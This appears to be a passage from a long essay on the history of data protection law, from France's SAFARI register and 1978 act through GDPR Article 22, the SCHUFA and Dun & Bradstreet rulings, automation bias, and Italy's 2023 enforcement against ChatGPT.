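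### SAFARI

In the early 1970s INSEE, the French statistics institute, was moving its population register onto a computer. The project was called SAFARI, a French acronym for an automated system for administrative files and a register of individuals. Its planners wanted every public body to file people under the same number, which most people already knew as their social security number. Offices could then have linked school, army, medical, tax and employment records. Vitalis (1976), in *Informatique & libertés*, argued that a shared number was more dangerous than collecting the most intimate facts, because even banal details can threaten a person when combined.

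In March 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* exposed the plan under a headline that translates as "SAFARI, or the hunt for the French". Critics compared it with the population files of the wartime Vichy government, which had collaborated with Nazi Germany. The prime minister forbade departments to link any more files without his permission and asked for a commission to propose safeguards. INSEE kept the register under a different name.

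The Commission Informatique et libertés (1975) found few cases in which computers had already harmed anyone's freedom. Private agencies that warned employers about supposedly untrustworthy workers, for instance, still used paper files. But the number of computers in government had more than doubled in four years, and safeguards would take time to work. The commission named heavier social control and greater inequality as the two main threats. Computers required money, skilled staff and large amounts of data, so they would mostly serve the state, banks and big companies.

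The commission deliberately looked beyond personal data. It asked how free people would feel if a computer study identified their valley as the best site for a dangerous factory, or led managers to close their workplace. Neither study would need a record about a named person. The commission warned that lawmakers who protected only private life would be easing their consciences with little effort.

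Hesse's data protection commissioner had feared that computer models would strengthen the government against parliament. The French commission feared that they would also give power to the specialists who built them. Suppose a mayor has to choose between two tram routes, and a model of the city's traffic ranks the northern one higher. She cannot check how the model works, so in practice the specialists choose the route. If they have secretly adjusted the program to favour the northern route, they have abused a power they were never given. The commission wanted model builders to disclose their data and reasoning, and officials to declare when they had relied on a model for decisions affecting people's liberties. It also wanted works councils, which are elected to represent employees, to have a computer expert paid for by the company, and parliament to have its own computing resources.

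### The act of 1978

Communist members put a rival bill to the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, in October 1977, warning that computers could become a weapon of a police state. Parliament passed the government's version that December, and it became law in January 1978. The final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), begins by stating that computing must serve every citizen and must not harm human identity, human rights, privacy or liberty. This principle was broad, but it set no test for deciding when a computer failed to serve the citizen.

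Article 2 barred courts from basing a judgement of someone's conduct on an automated profile of their personality. Public offices and private organisations could use such a profile when judging conduct, but not as the "sole basis" of their decision. A pension office could therefore let a computer calculate payments, because that involves no judgement of conduct, but a school could not expel a pupil just because a program had classed him as a troublemaker. Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

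The act also dealt with SAFARI directly. Using the national register to process personal data required a government decree, and the government first had to consult a new independent authority, the CNIL. Most other state systems also needed the CNIL's opinion, and the government could override an unfavourable one only with the agreement of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. If the CNIL did not reply within two months, a period its president could extend once, the law treated its silence as approval. Private companies only had to declare their systems. Decrees on state security files could remain unpublished.

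Apart from its opening principle, the act dealt mainly with information that could identify a person. It had no rule covering the tram model or the factory study, and it did not give computers to parliament or provide works councils with their expert. Vitalis had complained in 1976 that even the commission went only halfway, because its detailed safeguards mostly protected individuals.

### From a ban to a right

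The European Commission's 1990 draft of a data protection directive borrowed the French rule on public and private decisions almost word for word, but turned a ban on certain decisions into a right of each person not to be subject to them. The Commission explained that people lose influence when powerful institutions make decisions about them based solely on their "data shadow". The draft left out the stricter French rule for courts.

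The final directive of 1995 included the right as Article 15. It covered decisions with legal or other significant effects that rested solely on automated processing "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects", such as creditworthiness or performance at work. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) describes it as a qualified right, because a contract or a statute could justify an exception. While drafting the directive, the Commission had warned that decision makers might trust a machine's apparently objective result too much. But the article did not apply if a person made the final decision, even if that person always followed the machine.

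Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people have the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A machine may still decide alone if a contract makes this necessary, a statute allows it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for a human to step in, give their own view and contest the decision. *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* finds Article 22 apparently stronger than the 1995 version, but raises doubts about the protection it gives.

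| Law | Form of the rule | When a machine may decide alone |
|---|---|---|
| France, 1978 | A ban, for judgements of conduct | No exceptions in the article itself |
| EU directive, 1995 | A personal right | Contract or statute |
| GDPR, since 2018 | A personal right that the EU's top court treats as a ban | Contract, statute or explicit consent |
| United Kingdom, 2025 | A permission with safeguards | Almost any legal ground, with tighter limits for sensitive data |

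### A credit score in Hesse

Article 22 produced few major rulings in its first years. One came in April 2023, when an Amsterdam appeal court ruled on Uber's removal of drivers from its app for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the removals, but the court judged that the staff's role had been little more than symbolic.

The leading case began when a bank refused a loan to a German woman whom the court papers call OQ. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, had given the bank a poor score for her. The score estimated the probability that she would repay, based on how people with similar characteristics had behaved. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and argued that the decision was the bank's.

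She complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse, where SCHUFA is based. He rejected the complaint, and she sued. The local court noticed a gap in her protection. The bank had made the decision without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA said it had not decided anything. If both companies were right, neither had to explain the refusal to her.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice closed the gap by ruling that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The EU court also held that Article 22 is a ban in principle, so a company must comply even if nobody objects. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the three exceptions, and the EU court doubted that the German statute on scoring provided one.

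The ruling addressed a small part of the French commission's concern about model builders, because it made the company that produced the score answerable for its effect. But the Court did not explain how strongly a lender has to rely on a score for the ruling to apply. A bank that refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with a low score clearly relies on it strongly. If the bank refuses 60 of every 100 after looking at their pay slips, its lawyers can argue that the staff made the decisions.

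### What counts as an explanation

In an Austrian case, a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing about 10 euros a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, but the agency argued that its method was a trade secret.

The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the agency had to explain, in terms she could understand, which of her data it had used and how. Sending her a complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that the agency could tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For example, if an applicant scored 55 points and needed 60, the agency could tell her that she would have scored 63 if she had lived at her address for over two years, without publishing the whole model.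 If the agency claims that details are secret, it must show them to the authority or court, which weighs its interest in secrecy against her right to know.

This makes the right much more useful, since she can now spot a wrong address or challenge a factor. In substance, it resembles the French right of 1978 to contest a computer's reasoning. The explanation would still not settle whether a lender should count her address at all, since doing so might disadvantage people who move often for work.

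### Britain relaxes the rule

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. In June 2025 its Data (Use and Access) Act replaced Article 22. Companies may now leave significant decisions to machines on almost any legal ground they could use for other processing, including their own legitimate interests. The old limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Companies must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, ask for a human to step in and contest the result.

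The government wanted clearer rules that would not discourage useful automation, and customers benefit when a lender can approve a loan at midnight. But the safeguards now depend more on people using them. Suppose a lender's program refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them by mistake, and one in ten refused applicants asks for a review. If the wrongly refused are as likely to ask as the rest, a human will review only about 5 of the 50 mistakes.

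The EU's Digital Omnibus would keep the three exceptions in Article 22 but widen the one for contracts. People could no longer argue that a bank does not need an automated decision because an employee could have decided instead. The proposal would also replace the wording about a person's right with a list of cases in which a machine may decide alone, which would be clearer for companies and make them less likely to need anyone's consent. The package was still not law in early December 2026.

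### Why the United States chose differently

*The right to a human in the loop* (Jones, 2017) traces the difference between European and American law to two views of automation. European law gave people a right to a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in a machine's decision, to protect their dignity, while American law encouraged full automation because computers seemed fairer and more objective than people.

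American credit rules illustrate Jones's point. A lender that uses a statistically sound scoring system may count an applicant's age as a predictive factor, as long as the system does not mark older people down. A loan officer relying on personal judgement has less freedom to consider age. This distinction came from a fear that the officer might be prejudiced, and many Americans whom banks had turned away because of their race or sex had good reason to prefer a formula.

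The United States also had safeguards, but Congress wrote them for particular programmes and created no general right. In 1988 it required federal agencies to verify the results of computer matching independently before cutting anyone's benefits, and to let the person respond first. This came close to requiring a human in the loop, and it dealt with the kind of false match that had troubled users of the National Driver Register.

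### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

European law relies on a person to notice when the machine is wrong. Reviewers can help if they have time, information the machine lacked and permission to disagree. But Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, warns that people may approve a computer's recommendation because it seems rational, or because following it reduces their own responsibility. Psychologists call this tendency to trust computers automation bias.

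In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had volunteers watch instruments in a simulated flight task. Those without a computer aid responded correctly to 97 percent of the events they had to notice. Those with a mostly reliable aid responded to only 59 percent of the events that the aid failed to report. The volunteers were not trained pilots or loan officers, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere, but the aid made them less watchful.

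Some evidence also comes from real offices. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could receive. Clerks could change the result, but the digital rights group Panoptykon reported that they did so in 0.58 percent of cases. The program may often have been right, but clerks were short of time and some feared trouble with their managers.

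A reviewer's workload and incentives help to explain such figures. Suppose a loan officer has to check 60 automated refusals in eight hours, or one every eight minutes, and three of them are wrong. If she overrules the machine, she has to write a justification and may be blamed if the customer defaults. If she agrees with all 60, three people are wrongly refused loans, but she is right 95 percent of the time and her manager sees an efficient employee.

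Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. He argued that a human reviewer can make a bad system look acceptable, and that agencies should have to show that their oversight works before they use the system. European regulators had already issued guidance that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. An employee who only approves the system's decisions does not meet this standard, but it is difficult for outsiders to check whether a reviewer does.

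Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, argues that rules often backfire when they simply add or remove a human. She cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down a passenger jet in 1988, killing 290 people. By her account, the ship's system had initially identified the plane as an enemy, and none of the crew would challenge it. The Navy's inquiry put more of the blame on sailors who misread accurate data under stress, so the case is better evidence of poor cooperation between people and machines than of blind trust. Jones also cites a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs working with computers beat grandmasters and a supercomputer because they managed their machines better. She proposes seven "fair automation practices" for designing the whole arrangement, including tests for discrimination and a comparison of which tasks suit people and which suit machines.

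### Who gets a say

The French commission wanted employees, elected councils and parliament to have a say in how organisations used computers before the results affected anyone. Article 22 instead gives a right to the individual, who usually discovers a problem only after a refusal. This is partly because a court can deal with a refused loan, which has a date, a decision maker and a victim with a motive to complain. When influence shifts from a mayor to the people who built her traffic model, nobody in particular has suffered a loss that courts can remedy. The rule also had to fit into a law about personal data, which does not easily apply to a model that contains none.

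Vitalis quotes Stefano Rodotà, an Italian law professor, who told an OECD seminar in 1974 that the isolated individual was no match for the organisations that collected data, and that a government could use individual rights as an "alibi" for avoiding the larger problem. OQ's case suggests that he was too pessimistic about what one person could achieve. Her complaint changed the legal position of a company that holds data on about 68 million people. But the ruling came more than five years after her complaint, and she needed a court willing to refer her case to Luxembourg.

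Her success also depended on the score being about her. If a computer chose the commission's valley for a dangerous factory today, the residents might get a hearing under planning or environmental law. Article 22 would not protect them, because the computer would have assessed the land rather than them.

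## Which computer fears never became rules, and why

By 1990 data protection law was the best-known legal answer to the fears about computers, but parts of those fears had also gone into labour law, criminal law, consumer credit law and safety rules for particular machines. A fear that left no trace in a data protection statute may therefore have produced rules elsewhere. Others had weakened because the thing people expected had not happened. The six fears had roughly these outcomes:

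| Fear | Legal outcome by about 1990 | What no rule covered |
|---|---|---|
| Machines escape human control | Safety rules for aircraft, medical devices and similar machines; automatic halts in share trading | Any general duty to keep a computer system understandable and stoppable |
| Automation destroys jobs | Notice of mass layoffs, rights for works councils, union agreements | The decision to replace workers with machines |
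| Organisations keep secret files | Data protection, credit reporting and computer crime laws | Most police and intelligence files; the total amount of monitoring |
| Computers treat people as numbers | Limits on identity numbers in some countries; rights to see and correct records | The standard categories into which offices sort people |
| Experts and executives gain power | Parliamentary rights in Hesse; technology advisers for some parliaments | The models that officials and companies rely on |
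| Nobody can correct the computer's errors | Rights to correct records and dispute bills | Who bears the burden of a false match between accurate records |

Data protection law did most about secret files and errors in records. Whether lawmakers dropped the other fears is harder to judge.

### Jobs

No country made it generally illegal to replace a worker with a computer, but several gave workers a say in how employers did it. Under the West German Works Constitution Act of 1972, an employer needed the works council's agreement to introduce equipment for monitoring employees' conduct or performance. In the mid-1980s the Federal Labour Court applied this rule to computer systems. Suppose an insurer wants to replace most of its typists with word processors that count the keystrokes of those who stay. The works council can object to the counting, and a conciliation board decides if the two sides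 cannot agree. The council can also bargain for severance pay and retraining, but it cannot block the switch to word processors.

Unions elsewhere negotiated similar terms. In 1974 printers at the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* accepted computerised typesetting in return for lifetime job guarantees. Norwegian unions and employers signed a national agreement on computer systems in 1975. A 1988 American law required large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, whatever the cause.

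The fear of mass unemployment had also weakened. The number of Americans with jobs rose from about 71 million in 1965 to about 119 million in 1990. Western Europe had high unemployment in the 1980s, but most economists blamed oil prices, high interest rates and labour market rules more than computers. These totals do not show whether the typists and typesetters found equally good work. Still, legislators never faced the permanent mass unemployment that *The Triple Revolution* predicted in 1964, so the lack of a law against it is weak evidence that they neglected the problem.

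Labour law and data protection overlapped where employers kept records on staff. Privacy Laws & Business (1987) reported that a working party was drafting advice on how Convention 108, the European data protection treaty, should apply at work. Its subjects included cameras, telephone logs and genetic screening, such as the nuclear industry's use of a worker's family history to estimate the risk of cancer. The working party had to consider employees' rights as a group as well as their individual rights. In 1989 the Council of Europe recommended that employers inform or consult employees' representatives about such systems, but the recommendation was not binding.

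### Machines out of control

No legislature passed a general rule that people must be able to understand and stop a computer. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical equipment examined computers as parts of the machines they already supervised. This protected pilots and patients, but it did not cover computers outside those machines.

Share trading got its own rule after the crash of 19 October 1987, when American share prices fell by almost 23 percent. Many investors followed computer-based strategies that sold automatically as prices dropped, though economists still dispute how much this added to the fall. A year later the exchanges introduced circuit breakers, which halted trading for one hour if the Dow Jones index fell 250 points in a day, and for two hours if it fell 400. These addressed a worry Wiener had raised, that some processes would be too fast for anybody to interrupt.

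In November 1979, a training exercise that simulated a Soviet attack appeared on the live displays of the American air defence command. Officers checked the radars and satellites, found no missiles and cancelled the alert within minutes. The military changed its equipment and procedures, but Congress passed no law on how far a decision to launch might depend on a computer's warning, leaving specialists to deal with some of the dangers one system at a time.

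### Numbers, experts and errors

Some countries rejected national identity numbers. Portugal's constitution of 1976 banned a single national number for each citizen, and in the same year a West German parliamentary committee stopped a plan for a similar number as unconstitutional. Sweden kept its numbers, although critics there had complained about them in 1970.

Banning the number did not change the categories on official forms. For example, a widow might share a flat and all her expenses with her sister, but find that her benefit form offers only "single" and "couple". She can correct a wrong date of birth, but she has no right to a third category when neither of these fits. Clarke (2000) makes a related criticism in *Beyond the OECD Guidelines*, that offices run for efficiency have little regard for unusual circumstances because understanding them takes extra data and common sense.

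Fear of rule by experts led to advisory bodies more often than to rules. Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, and the French parliament created a similar body in 1983. Legislators could ask somebody other than a minister or manufacturer what a computer system would do, but the advisers had no power over officials who relied on computer models. Hesse went further by giving its parliament rights to information from government computers. No comparable law dealt with the power of company executives over their customers.

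Data protection and consumer law both dealt with computer errors. The American Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 let people dispute entries in their credit files, and the Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974 made card companies investigate disputed charges within a fixed time. Computer errors could also cause harm when no record was wrong. Between 1985 and 1987, a computer-controlled radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. Correcting the patients' files would not have helped, so the cases went to medical device regulators and the courts.

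### Where data protection law stops

Data protection law has gaps even on its own subject, and critics have concentrated on five of them.

One fear that never became a rule was harm to groups. *From Privacy to Infrastructure Regulation* (Yang and Yan, 2026) mentions British police maps that sort neighbourhoods by their level of crime, which can lead to higher insurance premiums and lower property values. If a map showed 40 burglaries a year on an estate of 1,000 homes and 10 in the 1,000 homes across the road, an insurer might raise its prices for the whole estate. At least 960 households that had no burglary would then pay more. The map names nobody and its figures are accurate, so the residents have nothing to correct. Discrimination law may help if most of them belong to one ethnic group, but living on the estate is not a protected characteristic. Norway and Denmark extended parts of their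 early data protection laws to organisations such as companies, but that would not cover the residents, who are not an organisation with its own file.

The law also struggles with inferences drawn about people from data that others shared. Suppose a bank offers a discount to customers who share their phones' location history, and 2,000 of its 200,000 customers accept. Among them, 9 percent of those who regularly sleep at two addresses fall behind on their loans, compared with 3 percent of the rest. Lena Hoffmann never shared her location, but her loan application mentions a second address because she looks after her father, so the bank charges her more.

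Lena has some rights, because the bank's estimate becomes her personal data once it is attached to her name. She can see it and perhaps demand an explanation. But she cannot withdraw consent to the data behind the pattern, because none of it is hers, and the 2,000 customers who consented did so only for themselves. Viljoen (2021) argues in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* that this is the normal case. The most powerful technology companies collect data mainly to find patterns in populations, which they can apply to anyone who shares the relevant features. Viljoen concludes that individual rights cannot represent everyone with a stake in the data and that democratic institutions should govern its collection. That would give people like Lena a say, but it would also let a majority decide how much of a minority's data to use. Giving everyone affected a veto would not work either, because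 it could block beneficial uses of the same patterns, such as tracing the causes of a disease.

Data collection can also be lawful and still excessive. In *The Whole World Is Watching*, the American sociologist James Rule points out that privacy codes limit data to what an organisation needs for its purpose, but largely let the organisation define that purpose. He asks readers to imagine a tax office that receives a continuous feed of every card purchase, share sale and bill payment. If its purpose is to find all undeclared income, nearly all of this data is relevant. The feed might catch more tax cheats, but it would also make everybody more cautious. Rule adds that most organisations could manage with less personal data.

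European courts have since done some of what Rule wanted. In 2014 the EU Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telephone companies store records of almost everyone's communications for up to two years. The court relied on fundamental rights, not on a detail of the data protection statutes. Such a court can rule that a particular scheme collects too much, but only after somebody brings a case. It judges one scheme at a time, and no one rules on how much all the schemes collect together.

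State security is the gap closest to the original fear of secret files. Police and intelligence agencies have good reasons not to show suspects their files, but Rule objects that the codes usually go further and leave almost all such monitoring unregulated. Sweden had the first national data protection act, yet five Swedes who asked the Security Police for their complete records did not get them and had to rely on a human rights treaty to challenge the files. In *Segerstedt-Wiberg and Others v. Sweden* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights held that keeping information about the political activities of four of them violated their rights to private life, free expression and association. It also accepted that national security could justify refusing full access.

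The last fear that never became a rule concerned the power of large record-keepers. Rule points out that American lenders can look up a score summarising almost any adult's borrowing history, while consumers have no equivalent for sellers, such as the average repair bill of a particular car over its first five years. The same technology could provide both, but manufacturers would have to hand over the data, and buyers are too poorly organised to make them. Data protection law would let a car buyer check her credit file for mistakes, but the lender would still know far more about her than she could learn about the car.

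Consent does not restore the balance, as some critics of the West German act had already argued. Rule adds in *The limits of privacy protection* that the codes treat a person and a large institution as equal parties to a bargain. Spiecker gen. Döhmann points out that courts and lawmakers also often neglected the rise of private data processors when the internet spread in the 1990s.

Spiros Simitis, who became Hesse's data protection commissioner in 1975, described the same problem in *Reviewing Privacy In an Information Society* (1987). He wrote that organisations constantly retrieved data about employees, taxpayers, patients, bank customers, welfare recipients and drivers, so privacy disputes had become conflicts that affected everyone rather than individual problems. Surveillance was becoming routine, and organisations increasingly used the information to enforce standards of behaviour.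 The extract reprinted in Dorsen's *Dignity, Privacy and Personal Autonomy* (2010) ends with a warning about long-term strategies to "mold and adjust" individual conduct. A law that relies on individuals complaining about their own files is poorly suited to these problems.

### Do these laws make surveillance more acceptable?

Rule had made a more radical objection in *Private Lives and Public Surveillance* (1973). Frohman, in *The Politics of Personal Information*, calls it the first major study of how organisations used personal records to monitor large numbers of people. Rule developed the argument with three colleagues in *The Politics of Privacy* (1980). In Clarke's summary, data protection laws were an "official response" that legitimised monitoring in exchange for limited procedural protections.

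Rule and his colleagues argued that data protection law can make monitoring easier to expand. When the public objects to a system of files, the law responds with notices, a right of access and a duty to correct mistakes. These make the worst abuses rarer, but accurate files also make monitoring more useful to the organisation, and a lawful system is harder to oppose than a secret one. The group read the American privacy study commission's 1977 report as an attempt to make monitoring as acceptable to the public as possible without limiting its growth or efficiency.

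The American credit industry partly fits the idea that legal protection helps surveillance grow. Public anger at hidden and inaccurate files led to the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, and the industry later scored most American adults. But it had strong commercial reasons to grow anyway. In 2011 Rule himself wrote that the United States had probably contributed more than any other country to the spread of surveillance, and that its privacy codes were fairly weak compared with those elsewhere. If legal protection were a major cause of surveillance, countries with stronger codes should have gone further. The United States also had the largest computer industry, which complicates the comparison, but the evidence suggests that the laws failed to stop growth that had other causes.

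Yang and Yan dispute the assumption that data protection should have stopped surveillance. They compare data protection to transport regulation, which uses licences, inspections, traffic rules and some closed roads to make traffic safer, not to end it. The German census judgment of 1983 fits this description, since the court demanded safeguards and the census went ahead four years later. On this view, critics who fault the law for permitting surveillance misunderstand its purpose.

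The comparison with road law explains the statutes well, but road law also includes decisions about where to build a motorway, and data protection law has few equivalents. Yang and Yan accept that the GDPR is an imperfect example of what they have in mind. They want less reliance on consent, more duties for institutions and more public participation in oversight. They say that unequal power, the sorting of people into groups and the manipulation of behaviour "are, or should be" a main concern of data protection. Much of the disagreement is about whether these already are a main concern or only should be.

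Courts can also narrow data protection laws after they pass. The statutes in China and Europe covered all personal data, but Chinese courts dismissed many cases in the 2010s because the data were not private or because claimants could not prove fault and causation. Some European courts likewise declined to apply the rules where they saw no invasion of privacy.

### The case for a narrow law

The main reply to the critics is that data protection law works, as far as it does, because it is narrow. Clarke, who thinks the laws have failed people, reports the practical defence that government agencies and businesses can cope with rules about data more easily than with the abstract idea of privacy, so the rules produce results sooner. Marta Novak's complaint about her gym depended on a narrow rule about data, because an official could check whether the gym had sent her the file.

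Hesse's law is a rare example of a broad duty and a narrow one in the same statute. The commissioner's duty to watch the balance of power led to little action, while the rules on personal data developed into a working system. This is only one case, and Hesse gave the commissioner few practical tools for carrying out the broad duty. The commissioner might have achieved more with a right to inspect the government's models.

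A narrow law is also easier to copy. Legislators in any country can define personal data and require access, accuracy and security without first agreeing on how a parliament should control its ministers. The OECD (2010) called its 1980 guidelines a "remarkable success". It had an interest in praising its own work, but it could point to national laws and model codes beyond its membership. By Rule's count, more than 60 countries had privacy codes by 2011.

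Many Asian countries modelled their data protection laws on Europe's, but studies have found poor drafting, limited enforcement and superficial compliance in many of them. Yang and Yan blame this partly on the law's association with privacy, an idea that has less appeal or a different meaning in many Asian and African societies. If they are right, presenting the law as a protection of privacy made it less effective in those societies, even though limiting it to personal data had helped it to spread.

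Even if a narrow law is better than a broad one, the defence does not explain why countries passed no second narrow law for the other fears. The town in the opening example could have limited the factory's soot and also restricted night lorries.

### Six reasons for narrowing

Six conditions might explain why legislators turned some fears into rules and not others: a person who could complain, an existing legal concept, a duty that officials could check from documents, organisations that could comply and keep operating, an event that forced a decision, and experts who took the fear seriously. The cases support some of these much better than others.

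Whether a fear had victims who could complain mattered less than one might expect in determining whether it became a rule. Someone refused credit because of a false entry is a better claimant than a parliament that slowly loses influence. But a typist who lost her job to a word processor also had a clear grievance, and hers led to bargaining and compensation, not to limits on computers. Hesse's commissioner received no complaints from citizens in his first months, and Sweden's licensing system did not depend on them. Complainants became essential later, when European laws moved from licensing to individual rights, so they explain more about how data protection law came to operate than about why it exists.

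Existing legal concepts helped decide which branch of law dealt with a fear. Americans already had a right to privacy, and Westin extended it to cover control over information. *Social and Political Dimensions of Privacy* (Westin, 2003) also included a claim to privacy for social groups and associations, but the Privacy Act of 1974 gave its rights to individuals. In Europe, privacy mattered less at first. According to Yang and Yan, the early national laws there rarely referred to anything like it, and lawyers had to build data protection as a new field.

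The lack of a legal concept could even lead to a new law. In the mid-1980s two British hackers, Robert Schifreen and Stephen Gold, got into the Prestel computer information service and reached the Duke of Edinburgh's mailbox. There was no hacking offence, so prosecutors charged the men with forgery. The House of Lords ruled in 1988 that entering someone else's password was not forgery, and Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act in 1990. The old law's public and embarrassing failure made a new one easier to pass.

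Most of the rules that emerged set duties that officials could check on paper. An inspector can see whether an organisation published a notice or answered a request, but cannot look up in a register whether officials with computers have become too powerful. Legislators did include vaguer duties. *Integrity and Security of Personal Data*, a 1976 issue of the trade monthly *EDP Analyzer*, warned managers that "accuracy", "integrity" and "security" were simple words that would be hard to put into practice. A vague fear can also yield a precise rule once somebody finds the right measure. Nobody can check whether markets are obeying a rule not to "run out of control", but it is easy to check whether trading halted after a loss of 250 points, a threshold nobody had needed to find before the crash of 1987.

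The strongest pattern is that organisations could comply with the rules and remain the same business. According to EDP Analyzer (1975), IBM prepared for privacy legislation by redesigning its personnel forms and dropping some questions from job interviews. In many cases it used up the old forms first. Relatively few employees asked to see their files. A contributor to Creative Computing (1976) expressed the general attitude, writing that the question was "not whether to discontinue computer technology" but how to keep its benefits while protecting citizens.

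Proposals that would have stopped existing practices usually failed. Sweden did not ban identity numbers or computer files on people, and the Privacy Act did not cover American businesses. Even rules limited to records seemed too sweeping for the private sector. Ware (1977), in *Computer Technology*, reports that the study commission concluded no single set of recommendations could cover such varied businesses. Efficiency could still take priority over privacy after a privacy law existed. The National Academies' *Engaging Privacy and Information Technology in a Digital Age* (2007) cites the political scientist Priscilla Regan, who identified seven bills from a single decade that explicitly traded privacy for expected gains in efficiency.

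Critics did stop some large projects, including the American National Data Center, the French SAFARI plan and the Swedish central population register. These were still plans that no tax office or bank depended on, so officials lost little by cancelling them beyond some embarrassment and the prospect of a better service. Once an organisation relied on a system, legislators regulated how it ran and rarely asked whether it should exist.

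Events often explain the timing of new rules. The Swedish census, the newspaper story about SAFARI and the Watergate scandal all came shortly before laws or official inquiries, and they directed attention to records. The Hedgehog Review's *Too Much Information* (2015) describes how American worries about the military, employers, hospitals and marketers came to focus on the "data bank", which was easier to picture than a general loss of power. But Hesse passed its act without a scandal, and Britain acted mainly to protect trade. The false missile alert of 1979 was more frightening than any census but produced no statute. It ended within minutes and injured nobody, and the people who understood it worked for the military.

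Expert doubt mattered most where few people had experienced the feared harm. When HEW's committee dismissed the idea of computers taking over in 1973, no organised group had a reason to disagree. The committee also doubted the popular fear of a single file on everybody, but took it seriously because offices were already exchanging records under Social Security numbers, which it saw as the first steps toward such a file.

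Critics of computers were easier to doubt when they did not show how the harm would happen. Clarke complained in 1988 that most accusations about computer surveillance were vague in this way. Wiener had been more specific, but his bottle factory was imaginary and nobody outside the military could inspect a real missile system. The Privacy Act of 1974 did not provide for revisiting the committee's judgement when computers improved.

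## Data protection law applied to AI, 2023 to 2026

When ChatGPT became popular in the winter of 2022 to 2023, the EU's AI Act was still a draft, but the GDPR already let national authorities order a company to stop using personal data immediately. Italy's authority, the Garante, was the first to issue such an order over a major AI chatbot.

### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed payment details of about 1.2 percent of the subscribers active during a nine-hour period. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, learned of the bug from the press and opened an inquiry, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). Ten days after the bug, its president issued an urgent order barring OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked Italian users and offered to cooperate,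 according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

Many people had other worries about AI that week. Elon Musk and thousands of others had just signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. Europol, the EU's police agency, had warned that criminals would exploit chatbots. The Italian news site YouTG mentioned both warnings in *Privacy, ChatGPT bloccata in Italia* and presented the order as a sign that Italy's institutions had also recognised the risks of AI that could imitate human behaviour.

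The order had four grounds. OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, and it had no legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train its models. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. It also had no age check, although OpenAI's terms excluded children under 13. None of these grounds concerned how powerful GPT-4 was.

In its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the Garante offered to suspend the ban if OpenAI met a list of conditions, most of them by 30 April. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April.

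| Condition | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Explain to users and non-users how it trains on their data | A new notice and a longer privacy policy |
| Stop relying on a contract as the legal ground for training | It relied on its legitimate interests instead |
| Let people object to the use of their data for training | An online form for everyone in Europe |
| Let people correct false statements, or erase them if correction is impossible | Erasure only, because it said correction was not yet technically possible |
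| Keep out young children | Users had to give a date of birth or confirm their age |

Europeans, including people who had never used ChatGPT, gained some useful rights from this. The response on corrections was weaker. Since the 1970s, data protection laws have let people correct a record, but a language model has no separate entry for each person. It consists of billions of numbers that make some words more likely than others, so there may be no single place to fix a wrong date of birth. A developer can more easily block answers about the person than correct the error.

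In December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of 15 million euros against OpenAI and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. The violations included the lack of a legal basis for training, poor age checks and failure to notify the Garante of the March 2023 leak (Chiara, 2025). OpenAI called the fine "disproportionate" and said it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the period concerned (AP, *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*). That implies revenue of under a million euros.

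A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The Garante could act alone in 2023 because OpenAI had no European office. In February 2024 OpenAI made its Irish company responsible for its European service, so Ireland's authority became its lead regulator, as the Bavarian authority was for Marta Novak's gym. The court held that the Garante had therefore lost the power to impose the fine by November 2024. The judge never considered whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, as the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga pointed out (PPC Land, *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, 2026).

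The rule serves a reasonable purpose, since a company should not have to answer to 27 authorities about the same conduct. But here OpenAI's new office ended a case about what the company had done before the office opened. More than three years after the ban, the case had produced no ruling on whether OpenAI could lawfully train its models on personal data from the web.

### Replika and DeepSeek

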